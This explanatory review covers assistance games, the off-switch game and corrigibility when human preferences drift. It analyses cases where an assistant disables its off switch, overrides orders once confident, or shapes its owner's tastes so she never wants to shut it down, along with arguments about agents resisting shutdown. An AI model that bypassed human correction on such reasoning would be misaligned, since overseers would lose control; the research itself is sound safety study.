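# Does preference drift keep assistance agents uncertain and deferential?

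## Assistance games, shutdown and changing preferences

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. AI researchers use it to study how a machine could serve someone without a written-out objective, and when it would let that person correct it or switch it off. The usual argument is that a machine uncertain about what the person wants has reason to accept shutdown, because the person's decision to stop it gives it information about what they want. Most versions of the model assume that the person's preferences never change.

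Suppose a household assistant cooks and shops for its owner. Last winter she wanted spicy food, but by spring she has gone off chilli and has started to give up meat. The assistant can infer her tastes only from what she eats, what she leaves and what she asks for. If her tastes keep changing, it never finishes learning them, so it might keep asking her what she wants and keep letting her switch it off. But the assistant also influences what she eats. Months of the same mild stew could leave her with settled habits, which would make her easier to cook for. Whether the assistant would keep asking or would settle her habits depends on details that the standard model leaves out.

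### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from someone's behaviour, and a robot that simply adopted the goal it inferred from its owner's mornings would want coffee for itself. The cooperative version (CIRL) has the robot pursue the person's reward instead. The game consists of:

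- a set S of world states, such as the contents of the fridge and the temperature of the flat;
- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that both players receive;
- a starting distribution P_0(s, θ), which both players know;
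- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which lowers the weight of later rewards.

Play begins with one random draw of the state and of θ. Only the person sees θ. In each period, both observe the state, act, observe each other's action and earn the same reward.

In the paper's example, θ is a person's taste for paperclips over staples, on a scale from 0 to 1, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person makes two items as a demonstration, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot's average estimate of θ is 0.5, making 90 of either kind has an expected value of 45, while making 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. Once the estimate passes 5/9, making 90 paperclips is the better choice.

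The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ, given what it has observed. Each action the owner takes updates this belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a given θ is proportional to the old one multiplied by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted as she did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the full state. Its hidden states are pairs of a world state and a θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's action depends only on the current world state and its current belief. Under these strategies, anything the owner has said affects the robot's decision only through those two quantities, so any reason to heed her, including when she tries to shut it down, must also come from them.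 The theorem describes the best the pair could do if they had coordinated perfectly before she learned θ, and real households have not done this.

### Letting the preference move

The definition calls θ "static". Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this assumption out as a factor in the transition rule. The probability of passing from world state x and preference θ to x′ and θ′ is

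T(x, a^H, a^R, x′) × 1(θ = θ′),

where the last term equals 1 if the preference stays the same and 0 otherwise. In their cooking example, a person who starts out wanting a sandwich cannot come to want tomato soup halfway through. To let preferences move, one replaces that last term:

1(θ_(t+1) = θ_t) becomes D(θ_(t+1) | θ_t, a_t),

where a_t is the assistant's action and D gives the probability of each possible next preference. Preference drift is change in θ over time that the agent cannot fully predict. If D is the same whatever the assistant does, the drift is exogenous: the owner goes off chilli no matter who cooks. If D varies with a_t, the drift is influenceable, and this includes the case where the assistant's action changes only its speed.

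An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An assistant is 95% sure that its owner wants mild food, and each week there is a 10% chance that her taste flips. Before any new evidence arrives, its confidence for next week is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. If eating mild food every night halves the chance of a flip, that confidence is 90.5% instead. Serving dinners that suit her current taste therefore also makes her more predictable, whether or not anyone intended that.

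POMDPs allow hidden states to change, so they can include the new term once the modeller has specified how the person acts given her current θ. The 2016 theorem is harder to extend because its proof assumes that the person privately observes θ only once, at the start, whereas under drift she makes a new private observation every period. The word "reward" also becomes ambiguous, since the same person may rate the same dinner differently on Monday and on Friday. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this problem with what it calls dynamic-reward decision processes.

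Whether θ changes depends on what it stands for, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP. If θ is something like a person's welfare, in the moral philosopher's sense, a static θ is a reasonable model, though its link to her behaviour may then be very complicated and she may not know θ herself. If θ is closer to how she feels from day to day, the static assumption "is just wrong". The example of the owner who has gone off chilli fits the second reading.

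When people are still discovering their preferences, an observer may think those preferences are drifting. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the person does not know her own θ at first and learns it by trying things. Someone new to both tea and coffee will choose differently in week one and week ten even though her θ has not changed. This learning eventually ends, whereas drift can continue indefinitely. In the paper's simulations, assistance that ignored the learning could leave the person worse off than no assistance.

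Drift may also end. *PEARL* (2026), on learning from users whose preferences partly change, excludes endless drift as "unrealistic" and argues that preferences settle after a transition. In its simulation, the rewards of three-quarters of the users shift over three rounds of training and then stay fixed for seven. This pattern is an assumption of the simulation and was not measured in people. It is plausible for a new diet or a new job, though, and where it holds, the assistant returns to the fixed-θ game after the transition.

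### Deference, corrigibility and three kinds of correction

Deference means letting the person's decision stand, including a decision to stop the agent, when the agent could bypass it. Corrigibility is broader and means not resisting shutdown, correction or modification by the people responsible. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) introduced the term for a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) lists the requirements from that paper. The system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. It should create sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown.

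If an assistant can influence how its owner's preferences drift, it can meet some of these requirements and not others. For example, it might halt promptly whenever she presses the shutdown button, but cook in a way that keeps her from ever wanting to press it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the human analogue of an employee who uses "manipulative social behaviors" to prevent any attempt to fire them.

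The owner herself can correct the assistant in three ways, each of which affects a different part of the model. One is to report a current preference, such as "no more chilli". The assistant treats the report as evidence about θ_t, revises its belief and carries on. As her preferences drift, the report gradually becomes less informative about what she currently wants.

The owner can shut the assistant down, which stops it from acting even if it has no idea why she did it. Pressing the off switch is also evidence that she is dissatisfied, since a contented owner would rarely press it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) derives an incentive for the assistant not to disable the switch from this evidence.

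She, or more likely the manufacturer, can also alter the assistant's prior or its model of her: P_0, the form of the reward function, or D. Her reports are a poor substitute for this. Suppose the assistant's model holds θ fixed, and each dinner she chooses counts as three-to-one evidence about her taste. After twenty spicy dinners the odds are about 3.5 billion to one, and she must choose twenty mild ones to bring them back to even. Because the model lacks D, it can represent her change in taste only as noise.

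An agent that trusts its model has no reason, within that model, to let anyone replace it. Carey illustrates the danger with a game in which a programming error flips a sign in the agent's reward function one time in ten. The faulty agent then insists on an action that loses 50 points for half of all owners, whatever it has learned about θ. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty function ranks obeying it below taking that action. The 50-point loss occurs in 5% of games and no game scores more than 2, so no human strategy has a positive expected score. If the designers hard-wire obedience to the instruction, and the agent cannot bypass it, the owner can expect a score of 0.9. Some recent work defines corrigibility to include correction beyond shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls goals corrigible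 if they "allow changes requested through designated channels".

### What researchers have built

For years, assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible houses. Its assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next action, and a tree search to plan with those predictions. Paired with a simulated player, it built about 26% of each house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke a block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

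However, all of those corrections are reports of a fixed goal. The software picks a house "at the start of an episode" and keeps it, so the player's goal never changes. The available moves are walking, placing a block, breaking one and doing nothing, with no way to switch the assistant off. Laidlaw and colleagues do identify one risk related to influence. They tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and warned that such an assistant might gain by keeping the player from building.

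Two successors from 2026 also hold the goal fixed. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study games in which a single human move can reveal the goal. They tie corrigibility to steering, meaning that the person should be able to convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Their counterexample is a robot that interprets the person's moves as if she were building alone. If there are two candidate shapes and the robot initially assigns the right one a probability below one third, nothing she does will get that shape built. A robot can therefore be far from certain about the goal and still be impossible to correct. A robot that is 100% certain of a fixed θ also can't update its belief if she later changes her mind.

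In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to language models, drawing θ once per conversation. Their agent asks a question only if the expected gain from asking, minus a penalty for asking, is greater than that from acting at once. On household planning tasks it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Where users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted without asking. Such an agent, if uncertain about the changing palate, would therefore ask the owner only if her answer could change the dinner. The design treats answers, corrections and ending the conversation as different user moves, but the user ends a conversation because she accepts the result, so that move is hardly equivalent to an off switch.

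Work that lets θ change is newer. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow a different preference every round but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play, so the drift is exogenous. Their algorithms approach at least 63% of the average reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight (a fraction of 1 − 1/e, the most that any efficient algorithm can guarantee under a standard assumption in complexity theory). If an adversary instead picks each preference after watching earlier rounds, the guarantee no longer holds. In some games with three preferences, any learning algorithm then falls short by at least one-sixth of a point per round, out of a maximum of one. This result does not describe an owner whose preferences the assistant has influenced, since she is not an adversary, but it shows how much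 the guarantee depends on preferences being unaffected by what the players do.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) studies preferences that switch a limited number of times. It proves that a policy that never uses feedback after acting has losses that grow in proportion to time, while one that updates after its first error following each switch makes a number of mistakes proportional to the number of switches. Feedback therefore remains useful under this kind of drift, but the result doesn't establish whether an agent would accept being shut down.

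Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, change the game itself the most. They replace θ with a set of goals in plain language that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. For example, "buy cake ingredients" becomes a vanilla cake for twelve, then one without dairy. Much of this is a person filling in details, which need not involve any change of taste. Their transition rule takes the agent's action as an input, so it can represent drift that the agent influences. They tested such an assistant on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, and in each domain at least one version matched or beat assistants without explicit goal tracking. They do not analyse shutdown or influence over the user in the main text. None of these games both gives the person an off switch and lets the assistant influence how her preferences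 drift.

### Two rival answers

One answer is that drift protects deference. The standard argument for accepting shutdown requires an agent that is still unsure what the person wants. If her preferences θ are fixed, each observation reduces that uncertainty, but if they keep changing, new uncertainty keeps arising. An assistant that knew its owner well in January knows her less well in June, so it can still learn from her complaints, her answers and her attempts to switch it off. On this view, the static model overstates the problem, and an assistant with an accurate model of a changing person would keep deferring for as long as she kept changing.

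The rival answer is that this same uncertainty lowers both players' reward, because an assistant that cannot tell what its owner wants this week will sometimes cook the wrong dinner. If its actions can slow or stop the drift in her tastes, or steer them towards what it already cooks well, it can avoid those losses without asking her anything or involving the off switch. It need not resist shutdown to do this, because an owner who has come to like what she gets has little reason to switch it off.

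## Why uncertainty about preferences makes an assistant accept shutdown

Both answers start from the claim that an assistant unsure of what its owner wants can serve her better by letting her decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors proved a version of this claim in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their model covers a single round with one robot, one person and one proposed action, so the person's preferences have no time to change. The effect of drift on the argument depends on the assumptions behind the proof.

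### The game and its two main results

The robot is considering an action a, such as booking a hotel for the person. The action is worth U_a to her. She knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act (a), carrying out the action without her consent, for instance by disabling its off switch. Both players then receive U_a.
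- It can switch itself off (s), and both receive 0.
- It can defer (w(a)), which means telling her what it intends to do and waiting. If she lets it go ahead, both receive U_a. If she presses the off switch, both receive 0.

Let π(U_a) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U_a to her. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better of the other two options:

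Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

where E is the average over the robot's belief.

Suppose a robot expects its owner to press the off switch 30% of the time, regardless of the action's value, U_a. Deferring to her is then worth 0.7 × E[U_a], which never exceeds the larger of E[U_a] and 0. The robot therefore gains nothing by keeping the switch working unless her choice depends on U_a.

A rational person, as the paper defines her, lets the action go ahead exactly when U_a is zero or more. Theorem 1 states that with such a person Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the robot thinks U_a could be either positive or negative. To see why, compare deferring with acting at once. The results differ only when U_a is negative, because she then stops the action and prevents a loss. Deferring and switching off differ only when U_a is positive, because she then allows the action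 and both players collect the gain. Δ is the smaller of these two benefits:

Δ = min{E[max(−U_a, 0)], E[max(U_a, 0)]}.

Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if U_a could have either sign. The robot can be 99% sure the action is good and still do slightly better by asking.

Under Corollary 1, a robot that is certain of U_a should defer only if the person is rational. If the robot knows that U_a is 5 and that she would mistakenly stop the action one time in twenty, deferring loses 0.25 on average compared with acting. If it knows that U_a is −5 and that she would mistakenly allow the action one time in twenty, deferring loses 0.25 on average compared with switching itself off. (The paper swaps the formulas for these two cases in its equation.) If the person never errs, a robot that is certain of U_a gains and loses nothing by deferring, so it has no reason to disable or protect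 the switch.

The argument still bears on whether advanced AI would resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome that way. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this leaves out what the agent learns from being asked to stop. The request is a credible signal that continuing could end very badly, so an agent that takes it into account may come to prefer shutdown. Thorstad cites the off-switch game as a standard version of this reasoning, and acknowledges that the reasoning would fail for an agent that was badly confused about human preferences or didn't care about them.

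### How much the assistant gains by asking

Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, gave a worked example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses it to test the result. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, so Δ is 8.

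Neth then makes Rob more confident. The booking could now be worth anything from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but the gain from asking, Δ, has fallen to 0.5, a sixteenth of what it was. The chance of a bad booking and the worst possible loss have each fallen to a quarter of what they were, and Δ is proportional to their product.

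A normal distribution shows the same pattern. If the robot's belief about U_a has a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person is rational, then

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. This is a special case of the paper's Theorem 2, which holds for any pattern of human choice:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with U_a, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. A rational person's chance of approving jumps from 0 to 1 at U_a = 0, so E[π′] is the density of the robot's belief at zero, φ(μ/σ)/σ. The chance that she overrules the robot is Φ(−μ/σ), the probability that the action is bad. If μ is negative, the same formula applies with |μ| in place of μ, and deferring is compared with switching off.

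For an action worth 1 on average, Δ is about 0.396 when σ is 2, 0.083 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. In the last case, asking adds less than half a percent to the action's value. The theorem still holds, but any drawback of asking, or any error, that loses more than that would make the robot act without asking.

The result depends on four premises:

- The assistant is uncertain whether the action is good for the person.
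- The person knows something about this that the assistant doesn't.
- She chooses well by the standard that the assistant serves.
- Learning from her is free and changes nothing else.

Later work has challenged each of them.

### Whether the assistant is uncertain

A designer could try to make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested this in a setup where the robot gets a noisy reading of a customer's preference before the game begins, and the designer can program it to treat the reading as noisier than it is. This makes the robot more willing to defer, but beyond a certain point it also makes the robot less useful. The customer does best when the robot is exactly as uncertain as correct Bayesian reasoning would make it, and excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. One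 attraction of preference drift is that it would keep the robot uncertain without such tampering.

Some ways of building an assistant remove uncertainty that it should have. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a first stage in which the person tells the robot about her tastes. In their example, she compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses her comparisons to estimate how much she would like other recipes. It then makes a new recipe, keeps to her usual one or lets her choose. They proved that when she sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her tastes.

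They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. When the robot kept only its single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. It sometimes deferred with the three methods that tracked uncertainty, which differed little from one another. The robot had the same evidence with every method, so its deference depended on whether it represented its remaining uncertainty about her tastes.

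An assistant can also lose its uncertainty by learning very efficiently. In the one-move games of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot becomes certain of the goal at once if each goal has its own revealing move, the person loses nothing by making it, and both players reason perfectly about each other.

This robot is corrigible in their sense, which concerns how easily the person can steer it. Their game has no off switch, but Corollary 1 implies that if someone added one, a robot certain of what the person wanted would be indifferent to it as long as she never made mistakes. If she made even occasional ones, the robot would do better to bypass her. Learning her preference quickly makes the robot easy to direct, but it also quickly removes the robot's reason to accept shutdown. Learning a fixed preference by ordinary means would remove that reason more slowly.

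### What each side knows

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know things that the other doesn't. In one of their examples, an AI assistant writes code to delete some of a person's files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

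| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has written. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. This policy earns 1 point on average.

They do better, earning 1.75, if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Old-version code does little harm on the wrong machine, and asking about it would lose 3 points whenever she runs version 1.0, because she would refuse. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

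Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is an optimal policy for the assistant if its information adds nothing to the person's, and that never deferring is optimal if the person's information adds nothing to the assistant's. When both have something to add, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code, and the pair averages 1 point. If she knows the full number, she can judge the riskier of the assistant's two types of code more precisely. The optimal assistant then asks only about that type and runs the safer type without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. With the full number, always asking would average only 7/6, because she would turn down some of the safer code that was worth running.

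If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring becomes optimal again. But letting it share only part of what it has seen can make it defer less often than if it couldn't communicate at all.

In all these examples, the bypassed person is better off, at least by the payoffs in the model. So good service and constant deference can conflict even when nobody makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about, so bypassing her may be worse than it looks in the model.

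### Whether the person chooses well

In the original paper's example, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car shouldn't control the off switch. The car is almost certain about what it should do, and a toddler pressing a big red button is hardly any evidence that something is wrong.

To model less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. The person lets the action go ahead with probability

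π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. The robot defers if it is uncertain enough to make up for her errors.

Benavoli and colleagues use a similar model, in which normally distributed noise blurs the person's judgement of which option is better. This makes the trade-off easy to calculate. For a robot whose belief has μ = 1 and σ = 1, Δ is 0.083 if the person judges perfectly, 0.054 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and −0.020 if the noise is as large as the robot's own uncertainty. In the last case, the robot would do better to act without asking.

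Neither the bell-shaped belief nor the particular pattern of errors is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any error rates. They found that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each of those cases. The robot prefers deferring to acting when

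P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average benefit.

(This condition comes from the paper's proof because the printed theorem has a wrong subscript.) The left side is the harm she would prevent, and the right side is the benefit she would mistakenly block. If her only fault is approving too readily, the robot has no reason to act without her, because a bad action does the same harm whether or not she approved it. Only unwarranted refusals count against deferring. The robot is therefore more likely to disable the off switch if its owner often presses it by accident or in a bad mood than if she hardly ever uses it.

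Neth applies this kind of reasoning to the hotel. Alice may mishear the question, deceive herself, or say what she thinks Rob wants to hear, and Rob may mishear her answer. Suppose her answer has a fixed probability of being the opposite of her true preference. In the confident case, Rob does better to book without asking once that probability exceeds about 1.2%. The table adds the same calculation for the original case and for a belief with the same average as the confident one but twice the spread.

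| Rob's belief about the booking's value | Book now | Ask first | Δ with no errors | Error rate at which Δ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −60 to 140 | 40 | 49 | 9 | 16% |

The 1.2% threshold assumes that Alice is as likely to refuse a trip worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If her errors instead follow the original paper's pattern, most of them concern trips she hardly cares about. She could then give the wrong answer about 8% of the time before Rob did better by booking without asking her. Neth's main point still holds, because for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would do better by not asking.

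Rob could also listen to Alice without obeying her. Suppose she answers wrongly 2% of the time, and she says no to the hotel. Rob would then think it 84% likely that she dislikes it, but he would still book it, because she would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't. He would be learning from her answer without deferring to it, since deferring means doing what she says. If Alice never errs, Rob makes the same choice either way, which is why the original result could treat deference as a way of learning.

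Neth grants that overruling Alice in such a case looks reasonable if Rob started with reasonable beliefs, but points out that nothing ensures this. Part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to write down the correct reward function. Once people can err, designers have to give the robot sensible starting beliefs about human preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard. In Neth's example, a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange, and it might go ahead without asking anyone.

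Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare, and who may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank every pair of options will treat the reversal as poor judgement, which weakens its reason to defer. The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't compare the options. A robot that assumes fixed preferences would also mistake a change of taste for poor judgement.

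### Whether learning is free

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare Theorem 1 to a standard theorem on the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of a decision. Suppose an agent can choose among several actions f, and can first learn which of several possibilities E is true. Then

Σ_E p(E) max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f].

The average value of choosing after learning is at least as high as the value of choosing now, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and take the action it would have taken anyway.

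The theorem assumes that learning has no downside, but real questions take up people's time. In the hotel example, if Alice loses 1 unit of value by answering Rob, asking is still worthwhile in the original case, where it gains 8, but not in the confident case, where it gains 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if sending messages reduces the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the robot for contacting them.

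A robot may also have ways to learn about U_a other than the person's decision about the off switch. In the original game, that decision is the only source. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

Good's theorem also requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet either condition. Designers may want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that doesn't assign precise probabilities when it has little evidence. It can be rational to refuse free information under the decision theories that describe such agents. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading.

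Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent will assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth notes that, however small this probability is, there is some situation in which the agent maximises expected utility by turning down information. The argument doesn't establish how common such situations are, but Neth replies that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the result is irreversible.

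Finally, asking must not change anything else. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might itself change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to cause such changes, but sets this possibility aside.

### Where changing preferences enter the argument

Preference drift directly affects two of the four premises: the assistant's uncertainty, and the fit between the person's choice and the standard the assistant serves. Drift helps keep the assistant uncertain, because each change gives the person new private knowledge.

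If her preferences change, her choice may fit the assistant's standard less well. In the one-round game, the same preference decides whether she presses the switch and determines the payoff. Once preferences change, the one behind her choice can differ from the one that determines the payoff. An assistant might serve the tastes she had when she bought it, the tastes she has today, or the tastes she will have when its work is finished. A decision that is sensible given her tastes today can be a mistake by one of the other standards.

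Suppose Alice's trip is six months away and Rob starts out confident that she will like the hotel. If her tastes may change before then, Rob becomes less certain about what the trip will be worth to her. If the spread of Rob's belief doubles while the average stays the same, Δ rises from 0.5 to 9, provided her answer matches what she will want when she travels.

But Alice answers according to her current tastes. If Rob serves the tastes she will have at the time of the trip, her answer counts as an error when she refuses a hotel she would later enjoy or approves one she would later regret. With the wider belief, Rob will bypass her once more than about 16% of her answers are errors of this kind, assuming that the errors are equally likely for good and bad trips and unrelated to how much is at stake. If Rob instead serves the tastes she has when she answers, drift causes no such errors.

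## How learning a fixed preference can end deference

*The Off-Switch Game* covers a single decision, but a household assistant makes thousands, and it learns something about what its owner wants from each order she gives. If her preferences never change, this evidence accumulates, and the assistant has less and less to learn from her next order.

### Obedience over many rounds

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses how a robot's obedience changes as it gathers evidence about a person's preferences. In each round of the model, the person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or picks a different one. An action a is worth θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists its features (for a dinner, say, the price and the amount of chilli) and θ lists the weight the person gives each feature. She knows θ, which stays fixed, while the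 robot sees only the features and her orders. Each round offers a new set of actions that doesn't depend on the robot's earlier choices, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

As in the off-switch game, the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)/β), where β again measures how error-prone she is. Milli and colleagues track the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows her order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the reward it expects from its own choice minus the reward it expects from following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than her judgement. The best possible robot acts on the average of its belief about θ, and its advantage is never negative.

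Their main result applies to any robot that acts on a consistent estimate of θ, meaning one that converges on the true value as orders accumulate. Over time, such a robot's obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best action available. In the limit it follows her when she is right and ignores her when she is wrong. (The theorem as written requires the estimate to equal θ exactly, with a probability that approaches 1. An estimate on a continuous scale will hardly ever do that, but one that is close enough picks the same action, so the conclusion survives.)

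If the person never errs, the best robot obeys every order, however much it has learned. So learning ends obedience only if the person sometimes errs. The same is true in the one-round game, where a robot that is certain what a rational person wants is merely indifferent to its off switch.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among 10 actions with 10 features each, with θ and the features drawn from standard normal distributions and β set to 2. The robot used the value of θ that made the person's past orders most likely. As it learned, its obedience fell until it obeyed her only when she ordered the best action, and its advantage rose to the maximum. By a rough calculation, a person with these settings orders the best of the ten actions a little under half the time, so the robot ends up ignoring more than half of her orders.

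In the long run, the assistant overrules a less rational person more often, but it takes longer to learn her preference because her orders are weaker evidence about θ. Suppose an owner likes either mild or spicy food, and the assistant starts with even odds but knows how often her orders match her taste. If they match 90% of the time, the odds on her true taste reach 1,000 to 1 after about four orders on average, and the assistant then overrules roughly one order in ten. If they match only 70% of the time, reaching those odds takes about twenty orders, but the assistant then overrules three in ten.

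This applies to an order to stop as much as to an order for soup. In another version of the off-switch game, the assistant expects an action to be worth 1 to its owner. Its belief starts with a variance of 4, and each time it observes the owner, it gets a reading of the action's value with a noise variance of 4. After n observations, the variance of its belief is 4/(1 + n). The table gives the assistant's incentive to defer, Δ, when it still expects the action to be worth 1, both for an owner who judges the action perfectly and for one who sees its value through noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

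| Observations | Variance of the belief | Δ if she judges perfectly | Δ if her judgement is slightly noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.396 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.025 | −0.006 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.004 | −0.027 |

When the owner judges perfectly, Δ shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. With the other owner, Δ turns negative at the seventh observation, and from then on the assistant does better by acting without her. Her judgment is as good as it was on the first day, but the assistant has become a better judge than she is, at least by its own estimate.

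That qualification matters because the robot's estimate of θ may be wrong. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot certain of θ never defers to a person who makes mistakes, even if its certainty is unjustified. A robot that is sure of the wrong θ will therefore bypass the person just as readily as one that is sure of the right θ.

### Staying on to learn

In these examples the assistant stops deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't wait that long. He calls the difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out with an AI that is unsure of its own goal. The case for deference begins with three premises:

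- The AI considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the one it should serve.
- No single outcome is close to the best under all three.
- The AI believes that people's behaviour tracks the right function. If U₂ is correct, then people left to themselves will produce an outcome that is fairly good by U₂, and likewise for the others.

Suppose the AI starts to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. By the third premise, this is evidence against U₁, so it now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It can pursue either of them, or look for a compromise, or let the programmers shut it down and carry on without it. It prefers shutdown if

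½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃),

where m is the best compromise it can find, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were correct.

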